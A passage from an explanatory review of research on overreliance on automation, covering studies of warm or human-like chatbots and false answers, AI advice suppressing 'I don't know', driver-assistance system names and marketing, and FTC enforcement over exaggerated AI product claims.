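Results differed between countries. Brazilians who used human-like versions reported more trust in AI and were more inclined to use it again. In Japan, the version with a name, emoji and casual style but no added warmth lowered both. Schimmelpfennig and colleagues conclude that the risks of human-like design depend on culture. That may be right, but the evidence for any one country is thin, with about 100 people for each version. Comparing six outcomes across three human-like versions and six countries also produces 108 estimates, about 5 of which would look significant by chance alone. According to the paper's abstract, the cues made the chatbot seem more human in all the countries, but the increase was significant only in Brazil, Germany and the United States.

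The game measures how much participants trust the chatbot to treat them fairly when they hand over points. This is different from trusting its facts, and no participant had to decide whether to believe a doubtful answer.

### Friendly answers that are wrong

*Chat but Verify* (2026) tested whether people believe a friendly AI when it is wrong. Liao and Sundar told 477 people that they were helping to test a new AI health assistant. Each person chose a question from a list and received a false answer, such as the claim that ginger can be more effective than chemotherapy in treating cancer. Some people used a highly conversational assistant and others a plainer one, and all of them then rated its credibility.

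People who had encountered the conversational assistant trusted it more. Liao and Sundar attribute this to the *negative machine heuristic*, the assumption that machines are mechanical, can't make subjective judgements and can't detect emotions. The conversational style made people less likely to apply this stereotype. If this explanation is correct, people trusted the assistant's facts more because it seemed less like a machine, which is odd, since a machine's ability to detect emotions has no bearing on whether ginger cures cancer.

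Every answer in the experiment was false. The result shows that a conversational style can make false health information more credible, but the style might make true information more credible by the same amount. In that case, people would accept more information overall without getting worse at telling true from false.

Liao and Sundar also tested a verification tool, with which users could check whether evidence supported the assistant's answer. Participants had one of four versions of the interface:

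- no verification feature
- a small icon warning that the information might be incorrect
- a button that users could click to check the answer
- a button that they had to click before they could continue.

McVerry's *Chatty chatbots can mislead users, but verification tools help, researchers find* (2026), a Penn State news article, reports that the icon alone did not lower trust, which fell only among people who clicked a button. Nearly half of those who had the choice clicked, and the rest left the false answer unchecked. People who chose to click may also have been more doubtful already. The compulsory button is better evidence that checking works, because the researchers decided at random who had to use it. But the answer was always false, so a check could never confirm it. With a real assistant, most checks would confirm the answer, and users might soon stop checking.

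In *The Decision to Verify*, Yazan, Situmeang and Verberne (2026) gave 199 people six multiple-choice questions, each with four options, and a chatbot that answered three of them correctly. One question asked which single man-eating animal has killed the most people. The right answer was a tigress, but the chatbot said a mosquito. A neutral version gave its answers plainly. A warm version gave the same answers with emojis, began with "Amazing question!" and offered to explore the topic further. Participants could also search the web.

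Yazan and colleagues emphasise that people agreed more often with the warm chatbot when it was wrong (p = 0.030). The effect was almost as strong when it was right (p = 0.057). The table gives rough percentages calculated from their statistical models for a typical participant who had received a wrong answer to the first question.

| | Neutral chatbot | Warm chatbot |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Accepts a right answer | 75% | 85% |
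| Accepts a wrong answer | 35% | 53% |
| Finds the right answer when the chatbot is wrong | 15% | 12% |

Warmth roughly doubled the odds that people accepted the chatbot's answer, whether it was right or wrong, and left them about as able to tell right answers from wrong ones. Warmth did not significantly change how many questions they got right, partly because someone who rejects a wrong answer to a four-option question can easily choose another wrong one. If the questions had been yes-or-no, with half of the chatbot's answers wrong, the same acceptance rates would have lowered the average score from 70% to 66%.

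These estimates are uncertain because the statistical models adjust for how much participants trusted chatbots in general and how hard they thought the question was for this chatbot. Participants gave both ratings after seeing the chatbot's answers, so if its warmth changed those ratings, the adjustment removes part of warmth's effect.

Trust in chatbots had much the same effect as warmth. People with more trust did better when the chatbot was right and worse when it was wrong, and their overall accuracy was about the same as other people's. Yazan and colleagues also cite a more worrying result from Anderl and colleagues, that people are worse at detecting inaccuracies in a conversation than in static text. This would mean that conversation leaves people less able to tell right answers from wrong ones.

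### When an answer replaces "I don't know"

A chatbot can be persuasive without being warm. The preprint *AI advice suppresses people's willingness to say "I don't know"* (2026), by Marcoccia, Quattrociocchi and Capraro, reports five experiments with 3,132 people. All participants answered or declined to answer the same six questions about small visual details in films, such as the colour of the turtle in the animated film *Momo* and the vehicle that Monica drives in *Like a Cat on a Highway*. Some had access to advice from an AI whose name they never saw, and others did not.

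The researchers wanted the advice to be wrong, so they picked details that online text rarely mentions and a model, Step 3.5 Flash, that got nearly all of them wrong. In the first experiment, people could query the model live. In the later ones, they saw wrong answers the researchers had saved from it. In some groups, people gained 10 cents for a right answer, lost 10 cents for a wrong one and got nothing for "I don't know".

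| Experiment | "I don't know", no AI | "I don't know", with AI | Right, no AI | Right, with AI |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1a | 36% | 6% | – | – |
| 1b | 44% | 3% | – | – |
| 2, no money at stake | 17% | 1% | 28% | 10% |
| 2, money at stake | 21% | 2% | 33% | 17% |
| 3, no money at stake | 32% | 2% | 28% | 11% |
| 3, money at stake | 41% | 8% | 27% | 16% |
| 4, no money at stake | 35% | 1% | 27% | 7% |
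| 4, money at stake | 39% | 7% | 27% | 14% |

Press accounts combine figures from different experiments. Constantin (2026), in *AI advice made people three times less accurate but twice as confident*, reports that "I don't know" answers fell from 44% to 3%, accuracy fell from 27% to 9%, and confidence rose from 30% to 76%. The "I don't know" figures come from experiment 1b, which had the largest drop. The accuracy figures pool people who had no money at stake. The confidence figures come from experiment 2, where "I don't know" was much rarer from the start, perhaps because asking people how confident they were encouraged them to guess.

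None of these numbers measures the harm that AI does in everyday use, because the researchers looked for questions that the AI would get wrong. They also tried the questions on three stronger models, GPT-5.5, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Gemini 3.5 Flash. The stronger models were often right, but all three got the question about Monica's car wrong.

A simple calculation shows how much depends on the choice of questions. Suppose people adopt the AI's answer a fraction *f* of the time, whether it is right or wrong, and otherwise do as well as people without AI. If the AI's accuracy is *a*, then

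accuracy with AI = *f* × *a* + (1 − *f*) × 27.5%.

When *a* is zero, the participants' observed accuracy of 9.2%, about a third of their unaided score, implies that *f* is about two-thirds. If the same people treated an AI with 80% accuracy in the same way, they would get about 62% of the questions right, more than twice their unaided score.

The scoring may also exaggerate the loss. Monica drives a Toyota Aygo, but the researchers also accepted "a car" as correct. Someone without AI could get credit for a vague guess, while someone who copied the AI's "Fiat 500" was marked wrong.

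The experiments do show that people with AI were too reluctant to answer "I don't know". This was reasonable when no money was at stake, since a wrong answer was no worse than a blank, but it lost them money when there was. In experiment 3, people without AI got 27% of the questions right and 32% wrong, and lost about 3 cents on average over the six questions. People with AI got 16% right and 76% wrong, and lost about 36 cents. Money made people slightly more willing to answer "I don't know" whether or not they had AI. Marcoccia and colleagues had predicted that AI would weaken this effect, but it did not. Among people with AI, money also reduced how often they asked for advice (4.5 times out of six, down from 5.3) and increased how many answers they got right.

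The AI was anonymous and came with no praise, so advertising can't explain these results. The answer alone was enough to stop most people from declining. No group received the same advice from a stranger or in hesitant wording, so the experiments can't separate the effect of confident delivery from that of having any answer to copy. Marcoccia and colleagues leave open whether people trusted the AI, found it easier to commit themselves once they had an answer in front of them, or took its fluency as a sign of knowledge.

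A short conversation can also raise confidence without raising accuracy. In the first experiment of *Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?* (2026), people talked to an assistant for just over a minute at a time about questions they had already answered. In the final conversations, about answers they had been unsure of, their confidence rose from 21% to 76%, while their accuracy went from 50% to 47%.

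Other research suggests that confident wording is only part of the problem. *Lost Before Translation* (2026) studied scientific texts that had passed repeatedly from one AI to another. Readers found these versions more credible than the originals, even when the original had been full of caveats, but they were no more inclined to use artificial sweeteners, the behaviour the researchers asked about. *It Matters How You Say It* (2026) compared eight styles of AI advice for checking facts. Adversarial styles improved people's accuracy by provoking them to scrutinise the claims. The styles people liked best were not the ones that helped them most, so a company that chooses its chatbot's style by popularity may not choose the most helpful one.

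### A university's chatbot and ChatGPT

Branding is harder to study than tone, because products with different brands also differ in other ways. *Campus AI vs. Commercial AI* (Hannig, Trappen and colleagues, 2025) surveyed 526 students and employees at a German university that offered its own chatbot. The chatbot ran on GPT-4o by default, as ChatGPT did at the time, behind an interface with the university's logo and colours. The main comparison covers the 116 people who regularly used both chatbots.

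| | University chatbot | ChatGPT |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Trust (1 to 5) | 3.60 | 3.08 |
| Hallucinations noticed (1 to 5) | 3.23 | 3.85 |
| Privacy concerns (1 to 5) | 2.38 | 3.61 |
| Caution about hallucinations (1 to 5) | 4.18 | 4.13 |
| Wrong answers on a 50-question test | 50% | 38% |

People noticed fewer errors in the university's chatbot, although it made more errors on a test of common misconceptions. Hannig and colleagues suggest that the university's name and the lack of a standing warning in the chat window may have made users less alert. The test is too small to show that the university's chatbot was worse, because a gap of 6 questions in 50 could easily arise by chance. But it doesn't support the idea that users noticed fewer errors because there were fewer to notice.

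The gap in what users noticed could have other explanations. They used ChatGPT more often and for more purposes, so they had more chances to notice its mistakes. Part of the extra trust may also have been justified, because the university kept chats out of model training and people were rating more than accuracy.

People who trusted the university more also trusted both chatbots more, but they favored the university's chatbot by about as much as other people did. If the logo had led people to extend their trust in the university to its chatbot, that preference should have been larger. Trust also did not differ significantly between people who used only the university's chatbot and people who used only ChatGPT. A firmer test of the logo's effect would require an experiment that put different logos on one chatbot, as Klesel and Messer did with star ratings on one model.

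### Answers that appear unasked

In three of the experiments by Marcoccia and colleagues that used saved answers, people had to request the advice. In experiment 4, it appeared automatically beside every question. This made little difference to how often people declined to answer. With no money at stake, they declined on 1% of questions, compared with 2% in experiment 3. Most people had asked for the advice anyway when they had the choice. The default matters more for a search engine, because it shows AI answers to people who would never have opened a chatbot.

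Xu, Dash and colleagues (2025), in *AI summaries in online search influence users' attitudes*, showed 2,004 people mock search results on publicly debated health topics. Some pages had an AI summary that stressed benefits, others had one that stressed harms, and a control page had none. The summary appeared either at the top or in the middle of the results.

Summaries moved people's attitudes towards the position the summary took by about a quarter of a standard deviation. Summaries of harms also affected what people intended to do and which policies they supported, while summaries of benefits had no reliable effect on either. The control page contained no summary, so this comparison can't show that the AI label mattered. A paragraph written by a human editor might have been just as persuasive.

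The test of position is cleaner because people saw the same summary in different places. Moving it to the top strengthened its effect on attitudes by 0.17 standard deviations when it stressed harms and 0.10 when it stressed benefits, though only the effect for harms was statistically significant on its own. Position had no reliable effect on intentions or policy support. Top placement therefore seems to add slightly to the influence a summary already has. The experiment measured persuasion on disputed issues, not overreliance, since someone who moves towards an accurate summary has learned something.

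### The argument over human-like design

*Implicit Humanization in Everyday LLM Moral Judgments* (2026) lists false expectations and overreliance among the harms that earlier work attributes to human-like AI. It also notes a more recent view that human-likeness is a feature designers can use well or badly.

*Humanizing Machines* (2025) argues that human-like cues, such as a chatbot admitting a mistake or saying it is unsure, can lower exaggerated expectations. In medicine, a doctor may find it easier to assess an AI that explains its advice in familiar ethical terms. According to the paper, however, these cues backfire when a system displays more depth than the task needs. In the first study by Schimmelpfennig and colleagues, 76% of users wanted a chatbot that was more human-like than the one they had just used. In the second, more human-like versions did not increase trust across the whole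 sample.

The health experiment by Liao and Sundar is the best evidence on the other side. The two results are compatible, because a friendly manner may make a false claim about cancer more believable without changing how many points people stake on a chatbot after a conversation about cooking. Schimmelpfennig and colleagues warn that their findings may not extend to medical or financial advice, to voice assistants or to months of use. Longer conversations also give users more answers to accept, including wrong ones.

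Much of the disagreement is about whether it is bad for people to accept more of an AI's answers. Estimates from the experiment by Yazan and colleagues allow a rough calculation. Warmth raised acceptance of right answers by about 10 percentage points and of wrong ones by about 18. If these rates hold elsewhere, and accepting a wrong answer does as much harm as accepting a right one does good, a warm manner helps users on balance when the AI is right more than about 63% of the time. If a wrong answer does ten times as much harm, the AI has to be right about 95% of the time. A warm manner could therefore help people with pub-quiz questions but be dangerous when they ask about medication.

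## Names and marketing of driver-assistance systems

Many new cars can steer within a lane and keep a set speed and distance from the car ahead, but the driver must watch the road and be ready to take over at any moment. This is partial automation, or Level 2 on a scale from 0 to 5 from SAE International, an engineering standards body. At Level 3, the car does all the driving in certain conditions, and the driver can stop watching until the car signals them to take over. Tesla's Autopilot, Cadillac's Super Cruise and Nissan's ProPILOT Assist are all Level 2 systems, though their names suggest different amounts of independence.

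Overreliance on these systems means failing to supervise them, which shows in a driver's hands, feet and eyes. Researchers can record this with cameras and sensors in the car, while chatbot researchers rarely have comparable data. For example, the AAA Foundation for Traffic Safety's *A Multi-Method Approach to Understanding Drivers’ Experiences and Behavior* filmed 30 drivers on their regular commutes for six to eight weeks.

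Underreliance is harder to define for a car. *Habits, attitudes, and expectations of regular users of partial driving automation systems* (Mueller, Cicchino and Calvanelli, 2023) notes that the evidence on whether these systems make driving safer is mixed, so a driver who leaves the system off may lose some comfort without being any less safe.

### AutonoDrive and DriveAssist

Singer and Jenness (2020), in *Impact of Information on Consumer Understanding of a Partially Automated Driving System*, tested two ways of marketing the same driver-assistance system. They recruited 90 drivers around Washington, DC, who had never used partial automation. They used a 2018 Cadillac with Super Cruise and covered its logos. Half the participants learned to use the system as "AutonoDrive" from materials that stressed what it could do and how much work it would save them. The other half learned about it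 as "DriveAssist" from materials that stressed its limits and the driver's responsibility.

In each half, a third of the participants read a booklet, a third watched a video and a third rode along while a researcher demonstrated the system on a freeway. In the DriveAssist video, the driver rested her hands in her lap near the wheel. In the AutonoDrive video, she smiled with her hands behind her head, and the narrator read the section on limitations quickly and in a flat voice. Participants then answered a questionnaire, drove about 31 miles on a freeway with a researcher beside them, and answered a second questionnaire.

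The AutonoDrive materials described the system as "self-driving" and "autonomous", which is wrong for a Level 2 system under the SAE definitions that Singer and Jenness use. One DriveAssist passage also told drivers not to use a hand-held device, but the matching AutonoDrive passage did not. The experiment therefore tested slanted and partly inaccurate marketing, as well as a difference in name and emphasis, although Singer and Jenness state that neither version left out important safety information or included anything false.

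All but two of the 90 participants understood that they had to pay attention to the road at all times, but their beliefs about what the car would do in an emergency varied much more. The table shows the share who thought the system would probably or definitely handle each situation without the driver's help.

| Situation | DriveAssist, before driving | DriveAssist, after | AutonoDrive, before driving | AutonoDrive, after |
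| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| A car alongside starts moving into your lane | 4% | 18% | 42% | 49% |
| The set speed is too fast for a tight curve | 27% | 62% | 56% | 67% |
| A slower vehicle cuts in, leaving a very small gap | 40% | 71% | 67% | 82% |
| The driver loses consciousness and the car must stop | 71% | 78% | 67% | 68% |

The system could not detect cars alongside or slow down for a tight curve, so confidence in the first two situations was misplaced. It would, however, stop the car if the driver was unconscious and did not respond to a series of warnings. About three in ten people in each group did not expect this before the drive. The enthusiastic AutonoDrive materials did not correct this misunderstanding, and they raised confidence in many things the car could not do.

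Before the drive, 65% of the AutonoDrive group said the system would make them more willing to eat while driving, compared with 27% of the DriveAssist group. For talking on a hand-held phone, the figures were 45% and 13%. The missing instruction about hand-held devices could explain part of the difference in willingness to use a phone.

### Hands, feet and slow reactions

Video from four two-minute stretches of the drive shows that the marketing changed behaviour as well as beliefs.

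| | AutonoDrive | DriveAssist |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Hands away from the wheel, first stretch | 81% of the time | 61% |
| Hands away from the wheel, all four stretches | 88% | 77% |
| Feet away from the pedals, all four stretches | 70% | 54% |
| Drivers who took more than 5 seconds to retake the wheel | 23% | 6% |

All the differences in hand and foot position were statistically significant. Both groups had the system on for 92 to 93% of the route, though the researchers had asked them to use it as much as they felt comfortable.

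Super Cruise is designed to let drivers take their hands off the wheel while they watch the road, so hands-off time is not misuse in itself. Singer and Jenness did not report where drivers looked, which would be a better measure of supervision. But having hands and feet far from the controls makes it harder to react quickly, and the AutonoDrive group kept theirs further away.

The slow-reaction figures were measured when the car reached the end of its mapped area and returned control to the driver without advance notice. At 60 miles per hour, a car travels about 130 metres in 5 seconds. The AAA Foundation for Traffic Safety, which published the study, presents the difference between 23% and 6% as a finding in a fact sheet of the same name (2020). The full report is more cautious. Its planned comparison used a 4-second cut-off and found no significant effect of the marketing (p = 0.22). The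 percentages represent only about nine slow drivers in one group and two in the other.

Reaction times were hard to interpret because the researcher told drivers who reacted slowly to take the wheel. Some participants may have waited for the person beside them to react first. Others had experienced an unplanned handover earlier in the drive, perhaps because of sun glare.

The form of training affected reactions more clearly than the name and emphasis did. People who had ridden along on a demonstration were the least likely to take back control within 4 seconds (p = 0.043). They kept their feet away from the pedals 79% of the time, compared with 58% for readers of the booklet and 49% for viewers of the video. Their beliefs about the system were mostly similar to other participants', so they seem to have been more at ease but not more misinformed. They had just watched someone drive safely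 with the system for several miles. Demonstrations of other AI systems might have the same side effect.

Singer and Jenness cite a simulator experiment by Körber, Baseler and Bengler that supports the idea that descriptions of a system affect how drivers react. Participants read introductions to a Level 3 car that either promoted or lowered trust in it. Those in the high-trust group looked away from the road more, reacted more slowly to a dangerous handover and were more likely to crash. However, drivers of a Level 3 car are allowed to look away until it alerts them to take over, so the result may not carry over fully to partial automation.

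### After half an hour on the road

The two groups' beliefs grew closer during the drive, largely because the DriveAssist group became overconfident too. Before driving, the AutonoDrive group was significantly more confident about all eight possible collisions in the questionnaire. Afterwards, the gap was significant for three. The DriveAssist group's confidence rose significantly for five of the eight, while the AutonoDrive group's did not change significantly for any.

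Some false beliefs hardly changed. After the drive, 84% of the DriveAssist group knew that the system could not detect vehicles to its sides, compared with 44% of the AutonoDrive group. (These figures follow the report's text, because two of its tables seem to swap the figures for vehicles at the sides and behind.) *Driver Expectations of a Partial Driving Automation System* (Singer, Tefft and colleagues, 2024), the journal version of the study, concludes that most but not all of the differences persisted.

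Much of this is due to the route, a quiet freeway in dry daylight where participants rarely met a situation that could have proved them wrong. They had half an hour of apparent success and raised their estimates, like a chatbot user who never notices an error. Singer and Jenness describe a simulator study by Beggiato and Krems in which 51 people read accurate, overstated or understated accounts of adaptive cruise control, which manages speed but doesn't steer. Their beliefs became more accurate over three drives, and the group that had read the overstated account ended with the lowest trust. Beggiato and Krems's team later followed 15 drivers over ten trips on real roads. The drivers tended to forget limitations that they had learned about in training but never experienced.

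Singer and Jenness suggest that branding can influence people who know it is misleading. After the drive, 42% of the AutonoDrive group thought the name made the system sound more capable than it was, compared with 11% of the DriveAssist group, yet the AutonoDrive group overestimated the system more. Singer and Jenness don't report whether the people who found the name misleading were the same ones who overestimated the system, so their suggestion remains a guess.

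### Judging a system by its name

The AutonoDrive experiment cannot separate the effect of the name from the effects of the smiling driver and the cheerful narrator. A survey by the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS), a nonprofit research group, tested names alone. Interviewers telephoned 2,005 American drivers in 2018 and asked each about two of five real system names, chosen at random (Teoh, 2020, *What's in a name?*). They did not mention the car brands or describe what the systems did.

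According to IIHS's *New studies highlight driver confusion about automated systems* (2019), 48% of respondents thought it would be safe to take their hands off the wheel while using a system called "Autopilot". No more than 33% thought so for any of the other names. Respondents were also more likely to think napping would be safe with Autopilot (6%) than with the others (3%). Because the names were randomly assigned to respondents, this is good evidence that the name affected beliefs. But many respondents had probably heard of Tesla's Autopilot in the news, so its reputation may have mattered as much as the meaning of the word.

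Survey respondents also underestimated one system. Of the five systems, only Super Cruise allowed drivers to take their hands off the wheel, but most people asked about it thought this would be unsafe. Its name did not indicate that it worked differently from the others.

Tesla replied that the survey was "not representative of the perceptions of Tesla owners" and said it gives owners clear guidance before and during use (Teslakor, 2019). Few respondents had any experience with driver-assistance systems, so Tesla was right about whom the survey covered. The answers still matter for first-time users, because the AutonoDrive experiment shows that a first impression can persist even after accurate instructions and a first drive.

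### What owners say they do

In a later institute survey in 2021, Mueller and colleagues questioned 604 owners who regularly used one of three systems. They asked whether the owners had ever felt comfortable letting the car drive itself without supervision, and how often they did various things with the system on and off. The table shows the results alongside those of the name survey.

| | Super Cruise | Autopilot | ProPILOT Assist |
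| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Public, from the name alone: hands-off driving is safe | 33% or less | 48% | 33% or less |
| Owners comfortable letting the car drive itself | 53% | 42% | 12% |
| Owners who text at least sometimes, system on | 49% | 44% | 19% |
| Owners who text at least sometimes, system off | 14% | 18% | 10% |

Super Cruise's owners were the most inclined to treat their cars as self-driving, although its name had impressed the public much less than Autopilot's. This suggests that names were not the main cause of overreliance. An obvious reason for the difference is that Super Cruise lets drivers take their hands off the wheel for long periods, while the other two systems require hands on the wheel. Drivers who go that long without steering may reasonably feel that the car is driving.

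The systems also differed in their marketing and their owners, not only in their design. IIHS's *Despite warnings, many people treat partially automated vehicles as self-driving* (2022) notes that television commercials for Super Cruise showed drivers clapping along to a song, so advertising may have contributed even if the name did not. Most Super Cruise owners were over 50, while a quarter of Autopilot owners were under 35. Men made up about 70% of both groups but only half of ProPILOT Assist owners.

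Comparing each group's texting with the system on and off removes some of these differences. Switching the system on raised the share who texted by 35 percentage points among Super Cruise owners, 26 points among Autopilot owners and 9 points among ProPILOT Assist owners. People who would text in any car raise both the "on" and "off" figures, so they can't explain why the increases differ so much. The increases may still reflect who buys each car, since people who want a car that drives itself will probably choose one that comes close.

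There is some reason to doubt these answers. Interviewers reached 90% of the Super Cruise owners by telephone but only a third of the Tesla owners, and the rest answered online. Among Tesla owners, 10% said they slept at the wheel at least sometimes with Autopilot on, and 6% said they did so with it off. The second figure is hard to believe, so some respondents were probably careless or joking.

The two surveys suggest that a system's name mainly affects people who know little else about it, and that regular users learn more from what the car lets them do. A proper test would give everyone the same car and instructions but tell different groups different names for the system. Neither survey did this, and the AutonoDrive experiment changed the instructions along with the name.

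### Learning to satisfy the sensor

Carmakers use attention reminders, as well as names and manuals, to keep drivers attentive. The reminders begin with a message or a light and can escalate to alarms, slowing the car and locking the driver out of the system. IIHS's *Drivers quickly learn to skirt limits set by partial automation systems* (2024) describes how 14 people who had never used partial automation responded to such reminders over a month with a 2020 Tesla Model 3. At that time, Autopilot judged attention only by whether a sensor detected the driver turning the wheel slightly.

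The participants drove just over 12,000 miles with Autopilot on and triggered 3,858 warnings, or about one every three miles. For roughly half of the warnings, they had at least one hand on the wheel but weren't moving it enough for the sensor to detect. From the first week to the fourth, the rate of first reminders rose by 26%, while the rate at which those reminders escalated fell by 64%.

Camera recordings showed that, as the weeks passed, drivers spent more of the time around each reminder looking away, doing other things or keeping both hands off the wheel. The reminders were very effective at getting drivers to move the wheel, and drivers learned to nudge it within about three seconds and return to what they had been doing. Because this reduced escalations, a company that tracked only escalations would wrongly conclude that safety had greatly improved. This weakness is partly specific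 to the sensor, and Tesla has since added a camera that monitors the driver's gaze. The sample was also small, and one driver accounted for 12 of the 16 lockouts.

In a parallel study, drivers were more likely to eat, groom themselves or use electronics with Volvo's Pilot Assist on than with it off, despite the system's modest name. The 29 volunteers each drove a Volvo for four weeks, in three groups that used different versions of the software. In two groups, distraction with the system on rose in the second half of the month. In the third, which had improved reminders, it did not rise but stayed above 30% of the time. The researchers had recruited that group differently, so they could not say whether the new reminders helped. The journal version, *Behavior change associated with using partial automation among three samples of drivers* (Reagan, Cicchino and colleagues, 2025), stresses the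 need to study how drivers' behavior changes as they become familiar with a system.

Drivers seem to accept supervision more readily than carmakers might fear. Most owners whom Mueller and colleagues surveyed found reminders helpful and said they felt safer with them, including many who also found them annoying.

### From "Autopilot" to "Assisted Driving"

Regulators have focused on the wording carmakers use to market these systems. From May 2021, Tesla's website advertised "Autopilot" and "Full Self-Driving Capability", and described a system designed to make trips "with no action required by the person in the driver's seat". The cars could not do this without supervision. California's Department of Motor Vehicles, which licenses carmakers and dealers in the state, brought a case against Tesla in November 2023. Tesla then changed the name "Full Self-Driving Capability" to "Full Self-Driving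 (Supervised)".

On 16 December 2025, the California DMV adopted a judge's conclusion that both original terms were misleading and broke state law. The judge had proposed suspending Tesla's manufacturing and dealer licences for 30 days. According to *DMV Finds Tesla Violated California State Law* (2025), the department put the manufacturing suspension on permanent hold and gave Tesla 60 days to address its use of the word "Autopilot" before the dealer suspension took effect. *Tesla Takes Corrective Action to Avoid DMV Suspension* (2026) announced on 17 February that Tesla had stopped using the word in its California marketing and so kept both licences. The finding concerns what the advertising implied, and neither announcement mentions evidence that the names changed how people drove.

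Tesla renamed Full Self-Driving in Europe to help get it approved. Dutch regulators approved a more restricted version in April 2026 and stressed that a car using it "is not self-driving". In October, Tesla began to call it "Tesla Assisted Driving" on its European websites but kept "Full Self-Driving (Supervised)" on its American site, as Claims Journal's *Tesla Drops ‘Self-Driving’ Branding to Appease Europe Regulators* (2026) reports. 24matins' *Tesla : un changement de nom pour accélérer l’arrivée de la conduite assistée* (2026) adds that Germany secured the change and promised in return to support rapid approval across Europe.

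Customers seeking compensation face a harder task than regulators because they have to show who saw the claim. On 16 October 2026, the US Court of Appeals for the Ninth Circuit threw out an order that had let thousands of Californian buyers sue Tesla together over its website's claim that cars sold since October 2016 had all the hardware needed for full self-driving. The buyers could not show that every member of the group had been exposed to the claim, according to Claims Journal's *Appeals Court Blocks Class Actions Over Tesla’s Self-Driving Claims* (2026). The court did not decide whether the claim was false, and the case continues.

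Car buyers also hear unrecorded claims from salespeople. Singer and Jenness cite interviews with salespeople for six car brands in the Boston area, many of whom gave inadequate or inaccurate information about safety-critical systems.

### Does a new name change how people drive?

No published study seems to have examined whether drivers behaved differently after a company renamed its system. The closest evidence comes from a small experiment at Germany's Federal Highway and Transport Research Institute. Czupi and Shi (2025), in *Supporting Users’ Understanding of Driving Automation Systems*, showed 37 of the institute's employees videos of dashboard displays for seven systems, ranging from adaptive cruise control to remote driving. One group saw plain names such as "Assisted Mode", most of them with a short reminder of the driver's duties. The other saw names in the style of real marketing,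 such as "Premium Cruise" and "Ultimate Pilot", and no reminders.

The group given plain names identified the driver's role correctly 73% of the time, and the other group 50%. Plain names also helped people rank the systems by how much of the driving they did, although only 6 of 19 people got the whole order right, compared with none of 18 in the other group. The groups showed only a small, non-significant difference in identifying which activities each system allowed, such as watching a film or taking a nap (53% against 44%).

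More than half of the people who saw the reminders said they had used them to answer, so the names may have contributed little to the results. Nobody drove a car in the experiment, which Czupi and Shi designed as a preliminary check for a study on real roads.

Tesla's own records could provide a better test, but simply comparing Californian drivers before and after February 2026 would probably miss a real effect, because most of them had learned to use the system under its old name. A plainer name might reduce hands-off time among new users by 11 percentage points, the full difference between AutonoDrive and DriveAssist. If new users made up a fifth of drivers and nobody else changed, the average would still fall by only about 2 points, which a software update could easily hide. The Netherlands might be more informative, because its regulator approved the system about six months before Tesla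 changed the name. Researchers could compare Dutch drivers who started before and after the change, provided the software and attention reminders stayed the same.

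## Advertising claims, court filings and chat logs

California's case against Tesla was about what two product names implied, but some advertisements state a figure that can be tested. Workado advertised its tool for detecting AI-written text as 98% accurate. According to the Federal Register (2025), the US government's official journal, the claim covered all types of text from generative AI programs. In April 2025, the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which polices deceptive advertising in the United States, alleged that independent testing had found the tool to be 53% accurate on general-purpose text.

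Workado said it had developed its AI content detector using a wide range of material, including blog posts and Wikipedia entries. The FTC alleged that the model could classify only academic text effectively. According to Inside Global Tech's *AI Content Detection Company Settles FTC Allegations of Misrepresentations* (2025), the FTC alleged in its complaint that the model was trained only on academic abstracts and ChatGPT text. The detector may therefore have worked well on abstracts, and a customer who tested it on a few abstracts would have had no reason to doubt its results on a blog post.

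An FTC official said the product did no better than a coin toss, which may be too harsh. Inside Global Tech describes the 53% figure as the product's accuracy on AI-written non-academic text. If so, the product's value also depends on how often it wrongly flags human writing. Suppose a teacher runs 100 AI-written essays and 100 human ones through a detector that catches 53 of the AI essays. If it also flags 2 human essays, 96% of its flags are right. If it flags 47, only 53% are right, which is close to a coin toss. The teacher can't tell which detector she has from a single accuracy figure, whether it is 98% or 53%.

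Workado settled, so no court tested the FTC's figures. The FTC later finalized an order that bars Workado from making accuracy claims without reliable evidence and requires the company to email customers about the settlement.

DoNotPay, which sold "the world's first robot lawyer", promised that customers could sue over an assault without a lawyer and quickly produce "perfectly valid legal documents". In September 2024, the FTC alleged that the company had never tested whether its chatbot's work matched a human lawyer's, and that it employed no lawyers. DoNotPay agreed to pay $193,000 and to warn people who had subscribed between 2021 and 2023 about the limits of its legal features. The case is evidence that the company had no basis for its claim, but it doesn't show how often the documents were wrong or how many customers used them in place of a lawyer.

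### FTC enforcement in late 2026

The DoNotPay case was part of Operation AI Comply, a group of cases the FTC announced together. The campaign continued after the change of administration in 2025. Fleischaker (2026), in *"Operation AI Comply" 2 Years Later*, counts more than a dozen FTC cases about exaggerated AI claims in 2025. Many of the most recent concern claims made to other businesses. In August 2026, the FTC finalised orders under which Cox Media Group and two other firms will pay a total of $930,000 to settle charges that they deceived customers about an "AI-powered" marketing service called "Active Listening".

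Some of these cases record what happened to buyers. Click Profit promised thousands of dollars a month from online shops run by an "AI-powered system". According to Benesch's *One Year In, FTC’s “Operation AI Comply” Continues Under New Administration* (2025), a fifth of its customers earned nothing after fees and another third earned less than $2,500. These customers clearly acted on a false promise, but it was mainly a promise of money, and similar schemes attracted buyers long before they mentioned AI.

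In July 2026, the FTC proposed a much broader theory. According to *The FTC's National Nanny Returns* (Fentonmiller, 2026), the FTC argues that consumers expect the most accurate answers possible because AI companies market their products as helpful, so a company that steers its model towards other goals without saying so deceives them. Fentonmiller objects that the proposal doesn't identify a single deceived consumer. Noble and Tsukayama (2026) argue in *EFF Joins Call for FTC to Drop Its Disastrous AI Policy Proposal* that the government may not make itself the arbiter of truth.

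Experiments are needed to test whether the word "helpful" makes people expect accuracy. The tool video by Chen and colleagues did not reliably raise trust, so it offers the theory little support.

On 30 September, Bolt (2026) reported in *The FTC Has Launched a Major Investigation Into Top AI Firms* that the FTC had also opened an inquiry into the largest developers.

### Legal tools and the promise of no hallucinations

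Legal publishers sell AI research tools that look up documents before they write an answer, and some sellers promised that this would prevent hallucinations. Varun Magesh and colleagues at Stanford tested leading products, and UNC Law Library's *Handling Hallucinations* (2026) reports the hallucination rate as 17% to 33%. If errors were independent, a lawyer who asked ten questions would have about an 84% chance of getting at least one hallucinated answer at the lower rate and 98% at the higher.

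The journal article appeared in 2025 and covers older versions of the products, so its rates are out of date. The evidence from 2026 is a court case, which gives no new rate. In *United States v. Farris*, decided that April, a lawyer admitted using CoCounsel, an AI product from the publisher of the Westlaw legal database. According to Vaquill (2026), a company that sells legal data, the appeals court warned that the risk of errors remains even with tools from trusted providers.

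### A lawyer who could not find the case

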